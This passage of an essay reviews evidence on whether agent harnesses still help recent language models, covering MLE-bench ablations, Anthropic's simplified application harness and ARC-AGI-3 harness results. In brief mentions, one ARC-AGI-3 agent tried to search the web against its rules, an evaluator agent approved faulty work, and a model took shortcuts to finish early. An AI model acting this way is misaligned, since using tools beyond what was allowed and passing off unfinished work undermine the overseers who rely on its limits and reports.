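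Some of the small tools mattered. Removing both the hardware-and-time tool and the job tools significantly lowered the medal rate, to 50.6%. Removing only the job tools did no harm, so the agent probably needed to be able to check the time. It did better checking for itself than when the harness interrupted it at four points in the run to announce the time, which lowered the medal rate to 48.9%. The team also gave the agent eight short guides to good practice, on topics such as estimating a job's running time and recognising when to change direction, but these brought no significant improvement.

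The last ablation added more agents, on 14 tasks that were neither too easy for Gemma nor too hard for Kimi K3.

| Version | Medal rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malena alone | 55.7% | 48.2 to 62.9 |
| Encouraged to delegate to subagents | 45.2% | 38.1 to 54.8 |
| Three independent copies in parallel | 52.4% | 42.8 to 61.9 |
| Three copies that can message each other | 33.3% | 23.8 to 40.5 |

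Only the messaging version differed significantly from Malena alone, and it was much worse. Its messages, like the time announcements, reached an agent whether or not it had asked for them. The three copies also shared one machine, so this is a poor test of teams in which each agent has its own hardware. The paper leaves better forms of coordination to future work.

### Against four published harnesses

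A rebuilt component may perform worse than the original, so the team also ran four complete harnesses as released, with only necessary repairs. MLEvolve makes many separate calls to a model. Arbor has a coordinator that maintains a tree of ideas and gives them to other agents to test. AiScientist is closer to Malena, with written logs of its experiments and one main conversation that can call subagents. ScienceFlow runs one or more exploratory workers in parallel. Each run lasted 24 hours, and the medal rates were as follows.

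| Backbone | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | not run |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | not run | 20.0% | 22.2% | not run |

Brilliantov and colleagues describe this as 17 harness–backbone pairs, but four of the pairs are Malena's own, which leaves 13 comparisons. On medals, Malena was significantly ahead in seven, with no significant difference in the other six. On percentile, it was significantly ahead in nine and behind in one.

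The single coding session lost only once, to MLEvolve with Gemma as the backbone. The paper's main text understates this result, reporting that MLEvolve led on the mean estimate and that the intervals for the medal rates overlapped. The task-by-task comparison in the appendix puts MLEvolve 10.5 percentile points ahead, with an interval from 6.4 to 14.7, so a weak model clearly did benefit from the elaborate harness.

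The team repeated part of the comparison on 40 tasks from NatureBench, in which agents try to beat the published results of recent papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. It ran Malena, AiScientist and MLEvolve with two models each, giving four comparisons against Malena. With GLM 5.2, Malena beat the published result on 21.7% of tasks, AiScientist on 17.5% and MLEvolve on 10.8%. With Kimi K3, the figures were 26.7%, 27.1% and 11.7%. Agents can query the NatureBench scorer as often as they like, and their best attempt counts. MLEvolve typically made about half as many queries as the other two, which may explain part of its lower score.

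The harnesses had equal time but did not cost the same. With GLM 5.2, a Malena run cost about $12 in model fees and an AiScientist run about $2, because Malena's single session resends its whole history at every turn. Renting the hardware for a day cost between $24 and $85, so the difference mattered little here. It could matter more in interpretability, where many experiments on small networks take seconds and model fees may be most of the total cost.

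### Has training absorbed the harness?

Brilliantov and colleagues propose an explanation they call "post-training ate the harness". Developers increasingly use post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text, to reward models for planning, running and debugging code over many turns. They hypothesize that a model trained this way learns to do what the harness used to do, such as choosing what to try next, recovering from a failed step and deciding when a result is good enough.

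If so, the benefit of a coding environment should depend more on how much of this training a model has had than on its size. The DeepSeek V4 models offer some support. The preview versions did about equally well with chat and with a coding environment, while the final versions, which had much more of this training on comparable base models, did clearly better with the environment. This is only one model family, and the authors present the idea as a reason for further work, not an established result.

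The DeepSeek result also concerns the coding environment, whereas the objection is about the machinery built on top of it. Comparing MLEvolve with Malena across different backbones gives better evidence about that machinery. MLEvolve was 10.5 percentile points ahead with Gemma, but about 15 behind with GLM 5.2 and 9 behind with Kimi K3. MLEvolve did improve with stronger backbones, rising from the 43rd percentile with Gemma to the 64th with Kimi K3, but Malena improved more, rising from the 32nd to the 73rd. This comparison is close to the test of premise 3 described earlier, and the result is what the objection predicts.

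But besides being trained differently, Gemma is smaller than the others. Its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) is about a quarter the size of GLM 5.2's, which is a handicap in a session that lasts all day. When the team restricted GLM 5.2 to a very short window on ten tasks, its medal rate fell from 57.5% to 50%, although the intervals overlapped. All of these models are recent, so the comparison is between weak and strong models of about the same date and doesn't directly measure how long a harness stays useful.

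The agents' records give the hypothesis some more support, because they show that Malena carried out its own search. In the whale competition, it settled on a two-stage method within the first 17 of 80 saved checkpoints. One stage turned each photograph into a list of numbers, and the other found the closest known whale or flagged a new one. Malena spent the other 63 checkpoints improving parts of this method, for example by swapping in a different image network or raising the resolution, and could reuse its code and trained models each time. Search was still useful, but the model no longer needed a harness to direct it. This is consistent with Sutton's essay, which favours search.

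*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) found a similar pattern in much simpler tasks. It tested all 32 combinations of five common harness components (planning instructions, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection). On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 score of 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components, averaged over ten repetitions. When each component's contribution was averaged across all the combinations, tools accounted for 70% of the total, counting gains and losses alike, and planning instructions made the model worse.

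The best combination depended on the task and the model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model got 43% right with tools, structured reasoning and reflection, but only 22% with tools alone and 24% with all the components. On HotpotQA, adding reflection to tools hurt the smaller model but helped the larger Llama 3.1 70B. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the configurations Liu tried on HotpotQA all scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so the extra components neither helped nor hurt. Most of these figures come from single runs, and the components were mainly additions to a prompt, so the results are only loosely comparable with those of a system like MLEvolve.

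### How much the comparison can bear

A result of "no significant difference" doesn't show that two harnesses are equally good. With three or four runs per task, the study could easily miss a moderate difference. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor's medal rate was 5.6 percentage points higher than Malena's, and the interval runs from a 13-point lead for Arbor to a 2-point lead for Malena. To show that the two are equivalent, the team would have had to decide in advance how small a difference to ignore and then run enough trials to rule out a larger one. The team accepts that it can't say much about the size of some effects, but believes there is good support for the claim that Malena is no worse. That claim is well supported for GLM 5.2, where Malena was significantly ahead of all four harnesses, but not for the comparison with Arbor on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

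People also tend to tune their own system more carefully than their competitors'. The team tried to address this and reports what it did to each external harness. With GLM 5.2, every call in which MLEvolve forced the model to use a particular tool failed until the team fixed the problem. With DeepSeek V4 Flash at its highest reasoning setting, MLEvolve won no medals on a set of ten tasks, because the model deliberated at such length that the search explored little. At the medium setting it won medals in 25% of runs, so the team used that setting for the main comparison. These repairs were fair to MLEvolve, but they also show how much a harness's score can depend on details unrelated to its design.

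Four of the 30 benchmark competitions were faulty. In three, the files given to agents leaked test answers, and in the fourth, they lacked data that the task required. MLE-bench's maintainers knew about these problems but had put off fixing them to avoid invalidating results already on the leaderboard. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired all four for the comparison with published harnesses, but their search and autonomy ablations used the original versions. The competitions are also public, so the models might have seen winning solutions in training. The team compared Malena's code with 1,350 human solutions and found no sign of copying. This check wouldn't catch a model that remembered the winning idea and wrote new code for it, although the poor results with chat suggest that memory alone wasn't enough to do well.

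The main difficulty in applying this result to interpretability is that these tasks are scored automatically. A Kaggle agent can set aside some of its labeled training examples and use them to measure whether a change helped, which makes it much easier for the model to direct its own search. An agent that labels attention heads has no such check on its descriptions. The study therefore gives good reason to let such an agent choose its own experiments, but little reason to think its conclusions would not need outside checks. The result also does not hold for every scored task, since task-specific control still helps on the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3.

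The largest gain in the study also came from infrastructure that people had prepared, namely access to files and code execution. The strongest models benefited from it a great deal, as defenders of preparation would expect. But Brilliantov and colleagues got this infrastructure from OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that wasn't designed for Kaggle competitions. An interpretability team could probably also use a general coding tool and save its effort for what the tool lacks, such as access to the activations of a network too large for one machine.

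### Harnesses for fixing software

Some results from software engineering suggest that the choice of harness can matter a good deal. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source harnesses running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 300 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, where a fix counts if it passes the project's tests. The best harness solved 147, but 184 were solved by at least one harness and only 52 by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that even the best human design failed to solve 37 problems that the same model could solve in a different harness.

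That overstates the result, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Five runs of the same harness would together also solve more problems than any one run, and Hao and colleagues don't describe a control for this. Chance seems unlikely to explain everything, since each of the other four harnesses missed between 65 and 82 of the 184. But GPT-4o is much older than the backbones in the Malena study, so the two results are compatible if harnesses mattered more for the models of 2024.

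Harnesses probably still matter to some extent. *SWE-EVO* (2025), a benchmark of longer software projects, reports that GLM-5 and GLM-4.7 did much better in one open-source harness, SWE-agent, than in another, OpenHands. GLM-5 is closely related to the backbone with which Malena had its clearest wins. A strong model can still do badly in a harness that doesn't suit it, even if it doesn't need an elaborate one.

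*ReCreate* mainly proposes having a model write the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 read the records of GPT-5 mini's successes and failures on about 20 practice tasks in each domain, then revised GPT-5 mini's instructions, tools and memory. Across 13 sets of test tasks, GPT-5 mini averaged 66.2, compared with 60.1 for the best of three human-designed methods. Those three were general prompting techniques, so they were fairly easy to beat. Still, when GPT-5 mini wrote the revisions itself, it usually failed to beat the best of them. A weaker model can thus gain from scaffolding that a stronger model writes in response to the weaker model's actual mistakes, which counts against writing scaffolding by hand years ahead.

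Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, tested whether continued work on a single harness improves a coding agent. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, with the same Qwen model, twice on each of 50 bug-fixing tasks. The success rate did not improve significantly from the first release to the last, but the later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls.

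This doesn't show that the harness was useless, because the first release was already a working coding agent. The test was also small, and its ten-minute limit per task may have penalised later releases for making more calls. Releases with more new features tended to have higher success rates, though they cost more to run. Success rates were most likely to decline when a release changed how the harness communicated with the model or managed its context. The project's automated checks caught none of the declines that Ben Sghaier and colleagues document in detail. The checks tested whether the software worked, not whether the agent still solved problems. The developers could have caught these declines by running the agent on a fixed set of tasks before each release, but that is expensive for a project that puts out about ten releases a week.

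## An application-building harness simplified over three Claude models

Unlike Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who kept the model fixed while the harness changed, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic revised a harness for building web applications as newer models came out. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), he describes dropping one component with Claude Opus 4.5 and another with Opus 4.6, while keeping two others. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, the first model he used, in September 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the two discarded components were useful for about half a year at most.

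### What the components were for

The user types a short request, such as one for a retro game maker with a level editor and a playable test mode. A planner agent expands the request into a product specification, and a generator agent writes the code. An evaluator agent opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and sends the generator a list of faults.

An earlier harness, built around Sonnet 4.5, also used context resets. A reset ends the session and starts a new agent with an empty context window and a written handoff describing the state of the work and the next steps. The usual alternative is compaction, which summarises the older part of the conversation so the same agent can continue.

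The generator worked in sprints, building one feature at a time. Before each sprint, it proposed what to build and how to check it, and the evaluator raised objections until the two agreed. The sprint for the game maker's level editor had 27 test criteria.

| Component | Limit it assumed | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context resets | The model rushes to finish when it thinks its context window is nearly full | Dropped with Opus 4.5 |
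| Sprints | The model loses track of a long build | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
| Planner | The model builds too little from a short request | Kept |
| Evaluator | The model overrates its own work | Kept, but moved to the end of the build |

### The evidence for each change

Rajasekaran found that Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work early as its context filled, which developers call "context anxiety". Compaction didn't stop this, because the agent still had a long history. The problem was mostly gone in Opus 4.5, so he ran each build as one continuous session with compaction.

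Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, found independent evidence that the limit was real. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts even when it had plenty of room left in its context window, and that it consistently underestimated how much. Resets were only one possible remedy. Cognition instead turned on an optional million-token window and never used more than 200,000 tokens. That remedy didn't last either, since Anthropic withdrew the larger window for Sonnet 4.5 in April 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

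The evidence that newer models removed the limit comes only from Anthropic, and its accounts differ. In a 2026 talk, *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Rajasekaran's colleagues Prabaker and Wilson say that Opus 4.5 had context anxiety and Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives the most relevant numbers, comparing models on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much compaction it was allowed, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. This suggests that newer models write more useful summaries, which would make resets less necessary. But the models differ in many other ways, and Anthropic doesn't report a comparison of Opus 4.5 with and without resets.

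To test Opus 4.6 without sprints, Rajasekaran asked for a music production program that runs in a browser. The generator worked coherently for just over two hours before the first evaluation. That is good evidence that Opus 4.6 didn't need sprints on this task, but weaker evidence that Opus 4.5 had needed them. Rajasekaran gives no result for an Opus 4.5 harness that lacked only the sprints, so sprints may already have been unnecessary for that model. When he removed the sprints, he also moved the evaluator to the end of the build, which makes the effect of either change harder to isolate.

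When he left out the planner, the generator started coding without a specification and produced an application with fewer features. That is a failure only if the user wanted more features, and he had told the planner to be ambitious. Still, the planner cost only $0.46 in the music run, so it was worth keeping even if it helped only a little. He had also told the planner to avoid technical detail, because an early mistake would carry through the whole build. Wen and colleagues' agents likewise seemed to benefit from vague directions and do worse with detailed ideas chosen in advance.

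### When an evaluator is worth its cost

Rajasekaran gave the game-maker request to the full harness and to a single agent, both running Opus 4.5. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's application looked plausible, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a game he could play, although one level had a wall he couldn't jump over.

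The comparison used one run of each, and the two attempted different amounts of work. The planner turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints, so much of the extra money went on features the single agent never tried to build. The single agent also stopped after 20 minutes, so we don't know what Opus 4.5 would have built alone in six hours. Brilliantov and colleagues, by contrast, gave every harness equal time.

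The evaluator's findings were often specific. In the level editor, for example, it reported that the tool for filling a rectangle placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging. The evaluator took several rounds of revision to work this well. Early versions found real faults but then gave reasons to approve the work anyway. Rajasekaran read the logs, looked for places where he disagreed with the evaluator and rewrote its instructions. He found this much easier than making a generator critical of its own work. Prabaker and Wilson add that the team tried showing the evaluator the generator's record of its work but preferred not to, since the evaluator could pick up the generator's mistaken confidence.

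An evaluator helps only when it can catch mistakes that the generator makes and misses. These are rare on easy tasks, where the evaluator mostly adds cost, but common on tasks the model can only just do. Noticing that a button does nothing is also easier than writing the code behind it. Rajasekaran's test applications were close to the limit of what Opus 4.5 could do alone, and the evaluator found serious faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could handle many of the same tasks reliably without an evaluator. In the more demanding music program, the evaluator still found audio clips that couldn't be dragged and a record button that recorded nothing. But Claude couldn't hear the output, so the evaluator was much less help in judging the music, which Prabaker and Wilson describe as poor.

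The music program cost $124.70. The three evaluations cost $10.39 and the two rounds of repairs that followed them cost $42.77, together 43% of the total. Most of the cost of having an evaluator therefore came from acting on its findings. Prabaker says the run cost about half as much as earlier ones, but the application was different, so this doesn't show that removing sprints saved money.

Anthropic later added a separate grader, called "outcomes", to one of its products. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the grader raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over an ordinary loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. This fits Rajasekaran's explanation, although the company tested its own product and gave few details.

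Neither application building nor labelling attention heads has an automatic score like the one a single agent could rely on in machine-learning engineering. In interpretability, a second agent that tests each label on new prompts might therefore remain useful for some time, even if the first agent plans its own experiments. It would probably stop being useful first on small, familiar networks.

### Testing whether a component is still needed

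Rajasekaran's first attempt to simplify the harness failed. He cut it back radically and tried several new ideas at once, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which of the missing pieces had mattered. After that he removed one component at a time and looked at what changed. A team could turn this into a routine for each new model:

1. Write down the limit that the component assumes and the failure to expect without it. For sprints, the expected failure is a long build that loses coherence.
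2. Choose several tasks, including some that the model can only just do, and decide how to score them.
3. Run the new model several times with the full harness to see how much the results vary by chance.
4. Remove the component, change nothing else and repeat the runs. Compare quality and cost, and read the logs for the expected failure.
5. Leave the component out if the results are no worse, and otherwise put it back. Then test the next one.
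6. Compare the simplified harness with the original one.

Rajasekaran describes neither the repeated runs nor the final comparison. The final comparison is useful because small losses can add up, and because one component can compensate for the loss of another, as attention heads sometimes do. If both sprints and an evaluator prevent half-finished features, removing either one alone may appear harmless. To find out whether the older model ever needed a component, the team would also have to run that model with and without it.

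Sometimes it is better to keep the component. Sonnet 4.5 wrote notes to itself without being asked, so Cognition tried relying on them instead of its own memory system. The notes left out important details, and the agent's performance fell.

Anthropic also argues that outdated components can hold a model back, which is the stronger claim in premise 3 of the objection. It gives no figures showing that resets do this and says only that they add cost and delay. It does report a figure for another common design, in which the harness passes every tool result into the model's context. When Opus 4.6 could write code to filter the results first, its BrowseComp score rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. The model was better at deciding what to keep than the fixed rule people had built into the harness.

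The case for removing resets and sprints is much less precise than that. It rests on a handful of builds that Rajasekaran chose and largely judged himself, using models his employer sells. Prabaker and Wilson acknowledge that the team's quality scores are not very comparable between products or runs, and that the full harness mainly suits new projects unless a team customises and tests it extensively. The account is more useful for explaining why an engineer might drop a component than for estimating how much any component contributes.

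### Interfaces meant to outlast the harness

If components last only months, a team could put more of its effort into the interfaces between them. Anthropic did this in Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for customers. *Scaling Managed Agents*, by Lance Martin, Gabe Cemaj and Michael Cohen, divides an agent into a session, a harness and a sandbox. The session is a log of everything that has happened, and the system can add to it but not rewrite it. The harness calls Claude and passes on its tool requests, and the sandbox is where Claude runs code and edits files.

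At first all three shared one container, an isolated software environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. Debugging was difficult because engineers had to work inside a container that often held a customer's data. The harness was also built to look for the files it needed in the same container, which was a problem for customers who kept theirs on private networks.

In the new design, the parts communicate through a few simple functions. The harness calls every sandbox or other tool in the same way:

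execute(name, input) → string

The harness sends a tool's name and an input, and gets text back. If the sandbox fails, the harness passes the error to Claude, which can try again in a new one. If the harness fails, a replacement calls wake(sessionId), retrieves the log with getSession(id) and continues from the last event. Claude no longer has to wait for a sandbox before starting, and Anthropic says this cut the median wait for the first piece of a response by about 60%.

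The separate log also makes it easier to change how an agent manages its context. Compaction drops details from the model's context that a later step may need. Managed Agents keeps the full record in the session, and the harness can retrieve any part of it with getEvents(). Engineers can therefore replace the compaction method without losing the history. An interpretability team could store its experiments the same way, so that a newer model could read the original results instead of an older model's summary.

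Martin and colleagues say that these interfaces are "meant to outlast any particular implementation". They compare them to read(), an operating-system command that works the same way on a disk from the 1970s and a modern solid-state drive. This example shows that an interface can last for decades, but they chose an interface that survived. The function execute() also has a good chance of lasting, partly because it only requires a tool to accept an input and return text, which almost any tool can do. However, the input a particular tool expects can still change.

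Anthropic's release notes provide an early test of the design. The service launched on 8 April 2026 with a version label that customers had to include in their requests. In May, Anthropic let customers run sandboxes on their own infrastructure, the kind of replacement the design was supposed to allow. On 9 October it added "dynamic workflows", in which an agent writes a program that runs many other agents in phases and combines their results, still under the April label. Models could therefore set up their own workflows, as the objection predicts, without anyone replacing the underlying interface.

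But some behavior changed under the same label. In July, Anthropic changed how the service lists an agent's stored memories, and some previously valid requests began returning errors. In October, it limited agents to fetching web pages whose addresses had already appeared in certain parts of the session, to reduce the risk of data theft. A more capable model would not necessarily remove that risk.

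Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) says that customers can adopt a new model "without touching the architecture underneath". This is partly because Anthropic does the work of updating the harness for them. The release notes describe only the public interface, and Anthropic could change execute() or wake() without customers noticing. The service was still in beta in October, and seven months is a short test for an interface meant to last as read() has, though neither resets nor sprints lasted that long in Rajasekaran's harness.

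## ARC-AGI-3: a task where supplied structure still raises scores

Rajasekaran's newer models didn't need some of what he had built for older ones. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with an exact score, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still did better with a harness a developer had written for those games. General software made a much larger difference to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same date.

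ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds tests of general reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each environment is a turn-based game on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions, so they must experiment to learn what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels usually build on the rules of earlier ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 environments, while no frontier model reached 1% at launch.

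The score, relative human action efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a person takes. For a completed level, it is

min(1, (human actions / agent actions)²)

If a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the agent gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, and thinking between actions does not lower the score. An agent that tries everything until something works will therefore score badly even if it finishes the game.

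### Separating general from task-specific scaffolding

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) described an agent that had to write a program simulating each game, check the program against everything it had observed, simplify it, and plan its moves in the simulation before acting. Two months later, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) started with an agent that only had to keep a written description of the game, then added the other requirements in stages.

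With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, the agent with only a written description completed every level of the 25 public games, in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Sol therefore didn't need the full version's extra requirements to finish the games, though the full version scored higher and could also complete every level at a lower reasoning setting. With the older GPT-5.5, adding only the requirement to write a simulator lowered the score. These results fit the objection fairly well, but they don't show whether Sol needed the control program designed for ARC-AGI-3, because every version had it.

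In October, Rodionov (2026) tested this in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* by separating an agent's backbone from two kinds of scaffolding. General scaffolding, such as a shell, a file system and context management, stays the same for every task. Developers write environment-specific scaffolding for one family of tasks. An agent can depend heavily on its scaffolding even if all of it is general.

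His Baseline agent has only general scaffolding. It runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with files, a shell and Python, and a small control program tells it to continue if it stops early. A second agent, Stop-and-report, differs by one instruction. Baseline's prompt tells it to keep working until the task is done, whereas Stop-and-report's prompt tells it to stop and report whenever it is unsure how to proceed. Nobody answers the report, and the control program only reminds the agent of its goal and tells it to continue.

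The other two agents have scaffolding written for ARC-AGI-3. One is Stop-and-report with scripted restarts. When this agent loses a game, a script restarts the level, and the prompt forbids the agent to restart it itself. The other, which I'll call the specialised agent, is an updated version of the July agent that kept a written description. Besides having scripted restarts, it files its observations by level and attempt and follows a more structured series of prompts.

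Rodionov ran all four on the 25 public games, with two models at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks. The mean scores were as follows.

| Model and effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | With scripted restarts | Specialised agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
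| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

The specialised agent had no extra information about the games' rules. All four agents received a description of how levels and attempts work, including advice to restart only after losing. The general agents could also reorganise their records however they liked. Sol therefore had what it needed to build much of this structure itself, but still did better when a person had built it. Scripted restarts alone closed 34% to 60% of the gap between Stop-and-report and the specialised agent, although the script only enforced a rule the agent had already read.

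These results are evidence against premise 3 of the objection, that a model which plans for itself does better without what people prepared. At Sol's highest setting, the specialised agent's two runs scored 97.5% and 98.2%, while Stop-and-report's three runs scored between 87.3% and 93.2%. (Rodionov excluded a third specialised run, which scored 97.9%, because the agent had tried to search the web.) The evidence for scripted restarts is weaker at that setting, because their scores overlapped with Stop-and-report's.

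It is less clear why the structure helped. In every row of the table, the agents with higher scores also used more tokens, by a measure that weights input and output differently. The specialised agent may have used its information better, or it may just have done more thinking. Rodionov says his experiments can't separate the two explanations. He could test them by giving the general agent the same token budget and encouraging it to use all of it.

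The scoring rule may also help explain why structure mattered here when elaborate harnesses added little for strong models in machine-learning engineering. Every wasted action in ARC-AGI-3 lowers the score for that level, so a script that prevents occasional lapses helps more than it would in a Kaggle competition, where an agent that runs a bad experiment loses only some time.

### Would it help the next model?

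The specialised agent's lead over Stop-and-report was 18.3 points in the weakest configuration, then 18.8, 14.9 and 6.9 as the configurations got stronger. The lead may have shrunk because scores can't exceed 100%, and at Sol's highest setting Stop-and-report had only nine points left to gain. The specialised agent gained about three-quarters of what was left, compared with about 28% in the weakest configuration. We can't tell from these games whether Sol needed the structure less or had run out of room to improve, so we can't conclude that the next model won't need it at all. Sol is also newer than the public games and may have been trained on them, which could raise all of its scores and shrink the differences between agents.

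Another comparison in the table supports the objection better. At the xhigh setting, Stop-and-report with Sol beat the specialised agent with GPT-5.5 by six points. A developer who wrote nothing for ARC-AGI-3 and waited for Sol would therefore have outscored one who built the specialised agent for GPT-5.5.

More thinking could also replace much of the structure. When Rodionov raised Sol's effort from xhigh to max, Stop-and-report's score rose by 13.6 points and token costs rose by 9%. Switching to the specialised agent at xhigh instead raised the score by 14.9 points and token costs by 63%. Sutton would predict roughly this, although a developer who wants the highest score would still use both.

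A harness that helps on one task can also fail to help on another. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar environment with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Rodionov's specialised agent is much less narrow, since it has procedures for all ARC-AGI-3 games and no strategy for any particular one. But it files records by level and attempt, which would be little use for a task without levels or attempts.

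The instruction to stop and report transferred better to other tasks. Rodionov developed it on ARC-AGI-3, then tried it on AGI Maze, a set of grid labyrinths, and Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks. It raised the mean score in seven of eight AGI Maze comparisons and changed Terminal-Bench scores by between −1.5 and +2.3 points. The pauses may have helped because the agent chose when to stop. In Brilliantov and colleagues' study, messages that interrupted the agent at fixed times hurt performance.

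Practice was less reliable. Before some of the labyrinths, Rodionov gave agents seven tutorials with the map visible. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's score in all four comparisons, in one case from 66.7% to 58.2%. They raised Sol's score by just over two points at the xhigh setting and had mixed effects at max. Testing only GPT-5.5 and testing only Sol at xhigh would have led to opposite conclusions about whether to keep the tutorials. This makes it risky to prepare training exercises for a model that doesn't exist yet.

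### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published Astra's results on the Semi-Private games, which aren't publicly available. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

The Standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. The model can write notes and choose which to keep, but the harness doesn't preserve the model's private reasoning before each action. The Provider Adapter uses context management designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

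OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's July investigation into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly with the official harness. The harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

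Astra's results show the same effect. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for its best Standard run. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best Standard result. Comparing the two headline scores slightly understates the effect of the harness because they came from different effort settings. At the "high" setting that produced 99.9%, the Standard score was 54.8%.

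ARC Prize tested the same model on the same games and published both results together, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% isn't progress over time. But many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% Sol had scored on the Semi-Private games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison.

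Measuring progress requires a fixed harness. With the official harness, the record rose from 7.8% for Sol to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for Astra in September. Some of this very fast rise may reflect familiarity with this kind of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less.

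Rodionov ran his October experiments between 21 September and 10 October, after Astra's release, but didn't include Astra, so we don't know whether his specialised agent would help it. On the Semi-Private games, a specialised harness could add at most 0.1 points to Astra's score with the Provider Adapter, so testing this will require harder games.

### Is context management knowledge of the task?

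If context management counts as human knowledge of the task, the 99.9% score is a success for the kind of hand-built help that Sutton warned against. If it is general infrastructure, the score supports those who defend preparing interpretability research for future AI.

As quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use. Retained reasoning and compaction meet these criteria, since OpenAI also uses them in ChatGPT and Codex. They contain no information about levels, restarts or coloured cells, and they would work the same way for an agent labelling attention heads.

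An objector could reply that the Standard harness was the human intervention, since people had decided what the model would forget and Astra did better once they stopped. The earlier case of Opus 4.6 filtering its own search results was similar. The objection fairly describes how the score rose, but the software is still necessary, because no model can use reasoning that its harness has deleted. I think the 99.9% score therefore supports the defenders' claim about infrastructure. It doesn't support workflows written for a particular task, because Astra reached that score without one.

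The infrastructure works across tasks but not across models. ARC Prize can't read Astra's preserved reasoning, which relies on features OpenAI designed for its own models. A team that moved from Astra to Claude would need Anthropic's equivalent. An interpretability team can get this kind of context management from whichever company supplies its model, so it has little reason to build its own.

OpenAI's comparison may also understate how much general tools can contribute. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, while Rodionov's Baseline scored 89.6% on the same games with the same model. Baseline could write and run code and look at images of the game. It was also told the objective and the usual controls, which a player without instructions wouldn't be. The comparison isn't controlled, but the difference is much larger than the seven or eight points between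 Baseline and the specialised agent.

Astra also built its own structure when ARC Prize tested it in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols. It also wrote a script that checked its predictions against what happened in the game. Rodionov had supplied verifier programs in May to do much the same job. ARC Prize doesn't report how Astra would have done with ready-made versions of these tools, so we can't tell whether its own were better. But a developer who had spent the summer writing them would have saved Astra only the work of writing them.

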